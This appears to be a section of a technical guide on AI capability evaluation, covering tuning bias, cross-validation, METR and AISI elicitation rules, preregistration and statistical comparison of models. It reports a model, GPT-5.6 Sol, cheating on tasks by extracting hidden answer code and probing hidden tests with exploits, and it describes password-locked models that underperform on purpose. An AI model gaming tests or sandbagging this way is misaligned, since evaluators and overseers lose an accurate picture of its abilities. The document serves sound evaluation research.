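**Cross-validation** uses every attempt both to choose a setting and to score one, but never both at once. With ten attempts per setting, the evaluator divides them into five groups of two. For each group, the evaluator chooses a setting using the other eight attempts and scores it on the two left out. The evaluator then averages the five scores. The evaluator has to choose again for every group, because choosing once from all ten attempts and then cross-validating the winner's score lets the held-out attempts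 influence the choice, so the score is still inflated.

For per-model tuning, the groups consist of tasks, and for per-task tuning they consist of attempts. Either way, the result describes the method of choosing rather than one particular setting, since different groups may favour different settings. Bahuguna cross-validated by choosing on a random 32 answers to each question and scoring on the other 32, which lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama-3-8B. Smaller groups can also rule out some settings. Bahuguna had to exclude a vote of 64 answers because each half contained only 32.

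**Rerunning the chosen setting.** The evaluator uses all the original attempts to choose a setting, then runs that setting again and reports only the new runs. For per-task tuning, this is the same as making fresh attempts. For per-model tuning, a rerun on the same tasks removes the inflation from lucky attempts, but not the inflation from choosing a setting that fits those particular tasks. A prompt that happens to suit the suite's 79 tasks better than other tasks of the same kind will still suit them better in the rerun. This fit doesn't matter if the claim concerns only those 79 tasks.

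The evaluator can also use shrinkage, which reduces the winner's lead over the average setting by an estimate of how much of it is noise. If the scores differ no more than they would by chance, the reported lead shrinks to almost nothing. Shrinkage needs no extra runs. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, it removed most of the inflation on average, but with 16 selection items, errors in individual experiments still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Scoring only the starting and final versions on separate items is safer.

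*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reporting a tuned score. The study used two tuning programs to tune prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. In all four combinations of subject and program, scoring the winning prompt on the same data used to choose it gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than choosing and scoring on separate halves of the data in repeated random splits. Some of that gap may arise because choosing on half the data leads to worse prompts. The gap is small, as the formula predicts for a choice based on a whole set of questions.

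Their own method looks better than either in their tables, but the comparison is hard to use. The method averages the scores of the shortlisted prompts, with weights that rise smoothly with score, and they measure every method's bias against that average. With the weights they used, a prompt that scores 10 points higher counts only about 10% more. That makes the weighted average close to the plain average of the shortlist, so a method that correctly reports a better prompt's score would appear biased.

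### A check on 100 screening problems

Evaluators sometimes tune on part of the test set and check afterwards whether this changed the scores. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, did this for a method in which a language model works out a hidden Python function from example inputs and outputs. For each of six open models, they chose among four prompts and six temperatures using 100 problems from the evaluation set. When they recomputed their main table on the other 985 problems, no entry changed by more than 0.007.

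This is good evidence that tuning on those 100 problems barely affected the published averages, but weak evidence that the scores on the 100 were not inflated. The 100 are only 9.2% of the problems, so dropping them changes a published average by 9.2% of the difference between the average score on them and on the rest. A change of 0.007 could therefore come from a difference of almost 8 percentage points.

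Luck should inflate the score by at most about that much here. With an accuracy of about 0.2 on 100 problems, each of the 24 combinations has a standard error of 0.04. If their errors were independent, the best combination would score about 8 percentage points too high on average, which would change an entry by 0.007. The actual inflation was probably smaller, because all combinations were tested on the same problems and each entry averages five runs. But the check would have given a reassuring result whether the inflation was that large or smaller.

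The check also can't show that Chan and Cotterell chose the best settings. They acknowledge that differences of a few hundredths between combinations are noise. The screen was mainly useful for ruling out bad settings, like the quick sweeps that the institutes recommend, because accuracy varied by 0.18 across the combinations for one model and 0.15 for another. The check also doesn't correct for tuning only one side of the comparison. The rival method ran with the benchmark's default prompts, and leaving out 100 problems doesn't remove any advantage that a tuned prompt gives on the other 985.

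An easy improvement for per-model tuning is to publish the results on the 985 problems as the main results, which would lose less than a tenth of the data. This would not work for per-task tuning because every problem is used for screening, so dropping the screening problems would leave nothing to report.

### Plotting the best score against the number of settings tried

A tuned score means little unless readers know how many settings the evaluator tried. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried, using results the search has already produced. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had earlier proposed reporting the expected best of n runs.

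In one example, Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of a simple statistical classifier and a neural network. The simple classifier had the higher expected best score up to about 10 configurations, after which the neural network did better. A comparison at a single tuning budget would have shown only one of these results.

To draw the curve, sort the scores of the B settings from lowest to highest, as v₁ to v_B. If someone had tried only n of them, picked at random, the expected best score would be

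Σ_j [C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)] × v_j

The weight on v_j is the share of groups of n scores in which v_j is the highest. The unbiased estimate of pass@k uses the same counting. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the original formula is too low on average and derives this corrected one. The original in effect draws settings with replacement, so the same setting can fill several of the n places. For five settings that scored 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50, the expected best of three is 0.435 with the corrected formula and 0.409 with the original.

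The curve can mislead in elicitation because it uses the scores from the search, and the best of those scores rises with n even when all the settings are equally good. In the earlier example with ten attempts at one task, the curve would rise from 0.30 with one setting to 0.38 with two and 0.47 with five.

A second curve shows how much of the rise is real. It uses the same weights but replaces each setting's development score with its score on test tasks or fresh attempts. Suppose the five settings above, in the same order, score 0.30, 0.28, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.34 on test tasks.

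| Settings tried | Expected best development score | Expected test score of the setting chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.323 |
| 3 | 0.435 | 0.330 |
| 4 | 0.470 | 0.334 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.340 |

Tuning appears to have gained 18 points on the development curve, but only about 3 on the test curve. The test curve takes more runs to produce, because the evaluator has to run every setting on the test tasks, not just the chosen one. The evaluator must not then use the test curve to choose a setting.

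Both curves assume that the evaluator drew the settings at random, as in a random sample of temperatures. This assumption doesn't hold when the evaluator reads the failures under one prompt before writing the next, because the later prompts benefit from the earlier ones. In that case, a list of all the settings in the order they were tried, with their scores, is more informative than a smooth curve.

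### Bootstrapping with the choice repeated

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each. A common shortcut is to choose the best setting first and then resample only its results. This treats the setting as if the evaluator had picked it in advance, so the confidence interval leaves out the chance that slightly different data would have led to a different choice.

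To include that chance, the evaluator repeats the choice in every resample. For per-model tuning, the steps are:

1. Divide the tasks into development and test groups.
2. Resample the development tasks, keeping each task's results under all the settings together.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average in the resample.
4. Resample the test tasks and record that setting's score on them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recorded scores.

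For per-task tuning, the evaluator splits each task's attempts into two groups, one for choosing the setting and one for scoring it, then resamples within each group and chooses a setting again for every task. The split has to come before the resampling, because otherwise copies of one lucky attempt can land in both groups, and the choice and the score are no longer separate. Either version needs test results for every setting that a resample might choose. If the evaluator ran only the winner on the test tasks, the interval can describe that setting but not the tuning process.

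Repeating the choice of setting in each bootstrap resample doesn't remove the inflation from a score that comes from the same data as the choice. The bootstrap can estimate the inflation by comparing each resample's winning score with the same setting's score in the original data. This estimate tends to be too low because the original scores already differ by chance, and the bootstrap treats those differences as real. In the example with five equal settings and ten attempts each, the estimate would average only about two thirds of the true 17 points.

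The intervals can also be too narrow. Tang and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals for the expected best score in simulations with 50 configurations. The 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time once n reached 20, because a limited sample rarely includes the highest scores a longer search would find.

Near-ties cause a milder problem, since a small change in the data can switch the winner. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner from nearly equal settings. Using smooth weights instead raised coverage to between 93.7% and 96.0%, but those intervals apply more to the average of the shortlist than to its best member.

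## Rules for changing settings during an evaluation

An evaluator can keep the choice of settings separate from the score only by making no changes once the test tasks begin, which often isn't possible. A virtual machine crashes, the model refuses a task it could do, or the scoring code rejects a right answer, and the evaluator finds out only from the test results. Correcting such a fault makes the score more accurate, but an evaluator who is free to correct anything can greatly raise or lower the score. METR's 2024 guidelines therefore allow or forbid a change depending on what caused the failure.

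### METR's procedure

The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold. The evaluator then repeats a cycle of running the development tasks, finding the most important causes of failure and addressing them. METR lets the evaluator stop once they have addressed every major type of failure and no easily fixable faults remain. If new types of failure keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after addressing the five biggest causes. In both cases, the decision to stop depends on the failures, not on whether the score has reached a convenient level.

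The evaluator then runs the test tasks, reads the unsuccessful runs and sorts the failures into three categories. A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a small fix would remove it on almost any set of tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix might hurt performance on other tasks.

| Type of failure | Example | On the development tasks | On the test tasks |
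|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent's code cuts off part of the instructions | Fix all of them | Repair |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix them | Leave as failures |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the five most important types, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave, or repair if the evaluator decided to treat them as spurious |

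METR's guidelines are not entirely consistent about real failures. The summary says not to correct them on the test tasks, but the step-by-step list lets an evaluator decide during development to patch over a particular real failure on both sets of tasks.

A repair can take three forms. The evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the run continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is the most generous, because the run might have failed later for another reason.

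METR treats a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if the same piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply the missing fact. Such text could give today's date or explain the tools. If the model needed a hint about one particular task, METR treats the failure as real.

Other boundaries are much less clear. METR classifies giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. In the 2025 joint test, model F gave up in about 40% of its failed baseline attempts. Evaluators could cite the guidelines to justify either repairing all of those runs or leaving them all as failures.

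### Warning signs of overfitting and gaming

METR asks evaluators to look for several patterns and to explain in their report any that they find:

- **The development score is much higher than the test score.** This suggests overfitting, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. METR recommends also running a less heavily tuned agent on the test tasks, to see whether the tuning did harm.
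- **The score falls after the evaluator excludes or reruns some runs.** METR treats a significant fall as evidence of gaming, since a developer may want a capable model to look safe.
- **The model does much better on one task than on others of similar difficulty.** The task may be easier than its designers thought, or its score may depend heavily on luck.
- **Repeated runs of one task give very different scores**, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, the agent may sometimes crash, or a guess may be enough to score well.
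- **Success rates don't fall from near 1 on the easiest tasks to near 0 on the hardest.** Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest that the model can guess the answer.

Very different scores on one task are weak evidence when the task can only be passed or failed, because chance produces them too, as it did on about half of the InterCode tasks in the joint test. In the protocol that accompanies the guidelines, METR also reports that results can vary greatly between identical runs, even at a temperature of 0.

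Evaluators can check the procedure by applying it to an older model whose abilities they know. A harder check uses a password-locked model, which its developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation works, the model should score as well without the password as with it.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR would like a second team to test that declaration by trying to find one. It also wants a third party to be able to read the failed test runs and confirm that each failure is of a type the evaluator was allowed to leave unfixed.

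### How well the categories have held up

METR still cautions in its guidelines that it has not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are natural groups or that they behave as it expects. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its current methods and its model reports up to September 2026. It includes newer guides to alignment, control and the automation of AI research, but no revised elicitation guidelines.

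METR's August 2024 report on GPT-4o comes closest to a test. METR ran the model on 77 tasks, and annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of the mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs.

METR then tried to repair one type of spurious failure, in which the agent suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. In ten failed runs, it rewound the task to the point of the mistake, resampled the model's action until the mistake was gone, and let the run continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent got stuck repeating itself.

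This is weak support for the categories because the experiment had no control group. METR chose runs that had failed, and some of them might have succeeded on a second try without any repair. If the model's usual success rate on these tasks was 0.4, ten ordinary reruns would also produce four successes on average. With only ten runs, the true success rate after repair could be from about 12% to 74%. A better experiment would rewind the same runs to the same points and continue half of them without filtering the actions.

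Whether jumping to a conclusion counts as a spurious failure is also debatable, since it looks much like bad reasoning. METR considered it fixable partly because an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, recognised the mistake in all 20 cases METR showed it. But a checker that objected to every action would have done equally well on those cases, and a checker is only useful in a scaffold if it also accepts sound actions.

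The experiment does show why it matters how an evaluator repairs a run. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of its runs and 51% of the failures are spurious. Counting every spurious failure as a success raises the score to about 71%. If only four in ten of those runs would succeed after a repair, the score should be about 52%. METR's guidelines permit evaluators either to count spurious failures as successes or to repair the runs and score the results.

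### Failures get more scrutiny than successes

Under METR's protocol, someone should read the runs that scored below the maximum and find out why. The protocol has no such instruction for runs that reached the maximum, although evaluators should check that a few tasks don't dominate the total. Reviewers will therefore mostly find errors that made the score too low.

Correcting only the errors that lower a score can make it less accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed. A bug in the grader produced eight of the successes, and crashes stopped eight other runs that would have succeeded. The score of 0.50 is correct because the errors cancel out. An evaluator who reads only the failures will find the crashes, fix them and report 0.58.

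Reruns can also inflate a score when the supposed fault did no harm. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.30, and a harmless warning message appears in half of all runs, successful or not. After 100 runs, an evaluator reads the 70 failures, finds the message in 35 of them, blames it and reruns those 35. About 10 or 11 succeed the second time, which raises the score to about 0.40. This could easily happen in practice, because many of the failed runs that Kapoor and colleagues examined had met some obstacle, though it did not always cause the failure. Rerunning every run in which the supposed fault occurred, including the successes, avoids this inflation, and the score in this example would then average 0.30.

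METR's guidelines contain checks against overestimation. Developers should not train a model on solutions to the tasks. If a model seems to have memorised a task, the evaluator should look for specific evidence beyond a surprisingly high score, such as long passages copied from a published solution, or a complete working program where people would need several rounds of debugging. If the evaluator finds such evidence, they drop the task and recalculate the weights of the rest.

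METR recommends treating other undeserved successes much like spurious failures, but with a stricter condition. The evaluator should change and rerun a task only if its code clearly differs from its specification, or if people who attempt the task again find it significantly easier than before.

METR is stricter about discounting successes because it worries that evaluators could game a safety test by calling inconvenient successes spurious. That is a good reason when a low score lets a developer avoid adding safeguards. It doesn't apply when a developer is advertising a model's abilities, because the developer then gains from a high score and every repair helps raise it. The conditions also do little to exclude lucky guesses, which involve no bug and no memorised solution.

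Undeserved successes matter most for pass@k, since a single one marks a task as solved. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass rates of this kind are the main statistic AISI reports from its pre-release model tests. Reading every transcript from a large evaluation would take too long, so some institutes now use software to check them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating.

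### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the handling of doubtful successes. The evaluation estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

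| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two higher figures are extrapolations far beyond the longest task. The middle estimate's interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

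Each treatment rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have, because it didn't have to. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would do equally well without such a loophole. Excluding the runs would be reasonable if cheating were equally common on all tasks, but excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

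Another option is to close the loophole and rerun the task. METR's 2024 guidelines would allow this where the environment leaked an answer that should have been hidden under the specification. Rerunning takes more work, and a model that cheats this readily may find another loophole, but it is the only one of these options that produces new evidence about whether the model can do the task.

METR had a standard rule for handling cheating before it saw these results. Such a rule prevents an evaluator from picking the most convenient of the three figures, but it does not ensure that the chosen figure is accurate. METR instead judged the model's risk from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve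 the post, though METR states that their review did not change its conclusions.

METR believes that the wording of the scaffold's prompts and of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an automatic search for the highest-scoring prompt could select the one under which the model cheats most. Evaluators who tune prompts for agents should check for cheating during the search as well as in the final runs.

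### Fixing the procedure before the setting is known

METR's rules apply mainly after something has gone wrong, while AISI's elicitation protocol puts more of the work before the main experiment. AISI asks its researchers to establish a baseline, decide on a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also prevent data leakage, where information from the test tasks reaches the tuning process. They then find and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might improve its performance. AISI's post on the protocol, published on its *Science of Evaluations* page in July 2025, summarises a longer checklist and gives no rule for deciding which failures are egregious.

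AISI has an internal rule that researchers report negative as well as positive results in a shared format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Outside readers need the same information to judge how much selection could have inflated the best score.

Researchers in medicine and psychology often register their methods before collecting data, which is a more complete way to plan ahead. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to AI evaluations. Its protocol has six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluator deposits the plan in a repository that records the date. The evaluator then runs pilot tests and may adjust the plan afterwards, but must document each change. The final report lists and explains every departure from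 the registered plan.

Tuning might seem impossible to register, since the evaluator doesn't yet know which setting will be best. But the evaluator can register the method of choosing it. A plan for tuning the temperature for each task might read:

1. The candidates are temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The prompt, scaffold, tools and token limit stay fixed.
2. Make ten attempts at each task under each temperature.
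3. For each task, choose the temperature with the most successes. If 0.7 ties for first place, choose it, and otherwise choose the lowest of the tied temperatures.
4. Make ten fresh attempts at the chosen temperature and report only those.
5. Rerun any attempt during which the virtual machine crashed, whatever its result. Make no other repairs.
6. Count cheating as failure in the main score, and also report the score with cheating counted as success.

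Nobody can tell beforehand which temperature each task will get, but any two people who apply the plan to the same results will choose the same one. The plan also specifies in advance how to handle crashes and cheating, which an evaluator would otherwise decide after seeing how each choice affects the score.

Handwritten prompts are harder to plan for, because the evaluator writes each draft in response to the failures of the last. The evaluator can still register the development tasks, the days and tokens available, the maximum number of drafts and a stopping rule, such as METR's rule about the five biggest causes of failure. If the evaluator expects to rerun the test tasks until the result is precise enough, the plan should include that too, with the correction for early stopping that METR's protocol requires.

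Unforeseen problems will still come up. Carro and colleagues consider deviations acceptable as long as the evaluator explains them clearly. An evaluator can go further and give the decision about any repair to someone who knows what went wrong in a run but not whether the run succeeded, so that they can't favour repairs that move the score in a particular direction.

There is little direct evidence that registration improves AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, but they fitted five to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. Their evidence that registration reduces false positives comes from other sciences. They also write that the protocol doesn't suit very short timelines or purely exploratory work, and an evaluator with a few days of access to an unreleased model may face both. A developer testing its own model could also run the evaluation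 first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback discourages this, since a reviewer may demand changes that the completed runs can't satisfy.

Registration is most valuable when the result may be unwelcome. If a model crosses a threshold of concern, METR often recommends pausing to build better evaluations before taking expensive precautions. It acknowledges that developers would then be under intense pressure to build new tests that give the answer they want, and calls for independent experts to examine the new tests and their results.

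### What a report must disclose about tuning

In guidance that builds on NIST's January 2026 draft, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record what they changed at each step, why, and how the change affected the results. It also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded. Each log should have a label showing whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test. If evaluators attach these labels before a run begins, nobody can later present a disappointing final run as a debugging run.

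The Network's rules are stricter than METR's in that evaluators should not look at the final test items at all during tuning. They may still read the final transcripts afterwards, rerun the parts that a fault affected and record what they did.

Developers' own reports often fall short of this. Carro and colleagues examined some of the largest companies' recent system cards, the documents developers publish with new models. They found very little information about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had run others and left them out.

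A reader needs five pieces of information to judge a tuned score. The table gives an invented example for an evaluation with 79 tasks and a reported score of 0.48.

| Disclosure | Invented example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 24 (four prompts, each at six temperatures), with all their scores | How far luck could have raised the best one |
| Tasks used | 20 development tasks and 59 test tasks, with no overlap | Whether the evaluator tuned on tasks that count |
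| Attempts spent | Ten per setting on each development task (4,800 in total), then ten on each test task (590) | What the search cost, and how precise each score is |
| Changes made after seeing results | 30 crashed test runs, all rerun, which raised the score from 0.46 to 0.48 | How much the repairs added |
| Score before tuning | 0.41 under the default setting, on the same test tasks with the same repairs | How much the tuning added |

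In this example, tuning added 7 points. With 24 settings and 200 attempts per setting, luck alone could have raised the best development score by about as much. The reader can rule out luck only because the report states that the 0.48 score comes from 59 tasks not used for development.

Evaluators should measure scores before and after tuning with the same number of attempts and the same token limit. If they tune per task, they should also report the chosen setting and the search results for each task, since an average over tasks doesn't show whether the choices were based on large score differences or a single lucky attempt.

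Evaluators can't always publish everything, because a prompt that helps a model through a step in making a weapon may itself be dangerous, and developers often restrict what outside testers may reveal. Carro and colleagues allow for private registrations that the evaluator shares only with trusted reviewers. Even when the prompts have to stay secret, an evaluator can usually publish the numbers of settings, tasks and attempts, and the scores before and after tuning, because readers would learn almost nothing from them about how to do the task.

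## Statistics for comparing models and settings

Testing on tasks that weren't used to choose the setting removes the inflation caused by that choice, but chance still affects the test scores. In the invented disclosure, tuning raised the score from 0.41 to 0.48 on 59 test tasks. On another 59 tasks, the gain might have been twice as large or zero. How precisely an evaluator can measure such a gain depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and whether both scores come from the same tasks.

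### Attempts at one task are not separate tasks

Ten attempts at each of 79 tasks produce 790 results, but not 790 independent pieces of evidence about a model's ability. If a task is easy for the model, most of its ten attempts succeed together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts. With N tasks and K attempts at each,

variance of the average = (V + W/K) / N

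where V is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Extra attempts reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For 79 such tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Attempts per task | Correct standard error | If each attempt counts as a separate task |
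|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

The simplest remedy is to average the attempts at each task and then calculate the standard error from the 79 averages.

This assumes that the tasks represent a wider population of similar tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls the average over that population generalized accuracy, and the average over the benchmark's own questions benchmark accuracy. If a claim concerns only the 79 tasks, V drops out and the standard error with ten attempts falls to 1.5 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without clear evidence that they would differ on similar tasks. Most claims about dangerous capabilities concern the wider population, except when the danger lies in one particular task.

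Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can instead increase the total variance. Miller considers true/false questions on which a model's success rates at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the within-question variance W falls to 0, but the between-question variance V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is the same at both temperatures. With many answers per question, it is three times as large at 0 as at 1.

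### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 79 tasks and A leads by 0.11 on average. The evaluator subtracts B's success rate from A's on each task. If the 79 differences have a standard deviation of 0.35 (an assumed figure), the 95% interval for A's lead is

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.35 / √79 = 0.033 to 0.187

Now suppose the evaluator ignores the fact that the tasks were the same. If each model's success rates have a standard deviation of 0.40 across tasks, the interval is

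0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.40 × √(2/79) = −0.015 to 0.235

The same results now look compatible with no difference. The paired analysis is more precise because tasks that are hard for A are usually hard for B too, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 206 tasks for the same precision.

Pairing helps more when the evaluator also averages over several attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how far apart two typical models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With one answer per problem and no pairing, they must be 11 points apart. Pairing alone or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

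Wang found that, in paired comparisons on most benchmarks, random variation in a model's answers to the same question contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Extra attempts per question therefore reduce the standard error of a comparison more than that of a single score. In Miller's example, going from five attempts to ten reduces the standard error of one model's score by only 7%. If the true differences between two settings have a standard deviation of 0.14 across questions, the same increase reduces the standard error of the comparison by about 22%, from 3.3 points to 2.6.

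### Related tasks and many comparisons

Tasks may also come in groups, such as several attacks on the same piece of software. A model that knows the software will do well on all of them, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. Clustered standard errors account for this by including how scores within each group vary together. When Miller applied them to real results, the standard error tripled on one reading test with many questions per passage and rose by 10% on another.

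When tasks come in groups of g and results within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (g − 1)r). If the 79 tasks came in groups of about five and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the paired interval would widen to [−0.004, 0.224]. That interval includes zero, so an evaluator who overlooked the groups would wrongly report a significant lead.

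A cluster bootstrap resamples whole tasks, or whole groups of tasks, and keeps all their attempts. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the attempts within each task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the hierarchical version for agents that operate a computer, because resampling only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. However, the differences between task averages already include the random variation between attempts, so resampling the attempts counts that variation twice. In Miller's example with ten attempts, this makes the standard error about 7% too large, a much smaller error than the one caused by treating attempts as separate tasks.

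Comparing several settings makes a false positive more likely. With five equally good settings, there are ten pairs, and the chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level is about 29%. Suppose an evaluator compares four new settings with a baseline and gets p-values of 0.008, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. Without a correction, three of the differences look significant.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Only the first difference passes here, since the second p-value, 0.020, is above 0.05/3 (0.0167). The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/4 and accepts every difference up to the last one that passes, here the third. This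 method suits a search whose candidates are tested again on fresh attempts, because a false lead then wastes only some extra runs.

Either correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore runs and corrects all pairwise comparisons together. Evaluators often combine these methods. For example, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds, resamples whole tasks for its main result and applies Holm's method across five models.

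These corrections are of little use for per-task tuning. Comparing every pair of five settings on each of 79 tasks takes 790 tests, so the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.00006. With ten attempts per setting, a task would meet that threshold only if the model solved it every time under one setting and never under another.

### A statistical model with a term for each effect

A hierarchical model analyses all the results together instead of testing each task separately. It works with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a success rate of 0.30 to 0.41, but a rate of 0.05 only to 0.08. For one AI model on one task under one setting,

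log-odds of success = overall level + model + task + setting + (model × setting) + (task × setting)

The last three terms correspond to different choices an evaluator can make.

| Term | What it measures | Choice it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | How much better a setting is on average | Which fixed setting to use |
| Model × setting | How much better a setting suits one model than others | Whether to tune for each model |
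| Task × setting | How much better a setting suits one task than others | Whether to tune for each task |

An evaluator comparing several AI models should also add a model × task term, because models have different strengths, and a model × task × setting term if the best setting for a task may depend on the model. Estimating the three-way term requires repeated attempts for each combination of model, task and setting, because with only one attempt the evaluator can't distinguish the term from luck.

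The statistical model assumes that the values of each term come from a common distribution, usually a normal one centred on zero, and estimates the spread of that distribution. The resulting partial pooling pulls each task's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the task has few attempts. Suppose the task × setting values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model with a usual success rate of 0.30 appears to reach 0.54 on one task under a new setting. With ten attempts, partial pooling keeps about a third of that improvement in log-odds, which gives an estimate of 0.38. With 160 attempts, it keeps about nine tenths.

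Partial pooling makes extreme results less misleading, but it can hide a real exception. If a model succeeds eight times out of ten at the one dangerous task in a suite and rarely at the others, the pooled estimate for that task will be too low. The evaluator should also report the unpooled result for any task that matters on its own.

### Priors and the beta-binomial form in HiBayES

A Bayesian version also needs priors, distributions describing what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework and software from AISI for fitting such models. It recommends using mildly informative priors and checking what results they would predict.

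The priors on the spreads matter most here. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for several of the spreads in their examples, which puts about 95% of its weight on values below 0.2. An evaluator who copied this prior for the task × setting spread would nearly rule out a value of 0.5 in advance, and could wrongly conclude that per-task tuning helps little. A wider prior, with a scale of about 1, would let the results influence the estimate more. Repeating the analysis with both priors would show how much the choice matters.

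Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten repeats per task. Two of the AI models ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed, which an ordinary binomial model fits poorly unless it allows success rates to vary enough. They used a beta-binomial model, where each combination of model, task and effort has its own success rate θ:

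θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

The mean of θ is p, which comes from the log-odds formula, and φ controls how closely the rates cluster around it. When p is 0.5, about 41% of the rates are below 0.1 or above 0.9 if φ is 1, and nearly all are between 0.3 and 0.7 if φ is 20.

More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. To test whether effort matters, Luettgau and colleagues compared how well different statistical models would predict new data. Their beta-binomial model with terms for effort did better than a binomial model without them. The two models also differ in distribution, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from effort. A beta-binomial model without the effort terms would have been a better comparison. The estimated effects of effort are more direct evidence.

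Their equation has no task × setting term. It lets the effect of effort vary by model and difficulty level, and φ absorbs any other variation, including tasks that respond unusually to effort. For a single AI model, adding the term alongside φ would not help much, because both would describe the same extra variation in each count. To measure the task × setting spread for one model, an evaluator should use the binomial form with that term.

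### Estimating what per-task tuning could gain
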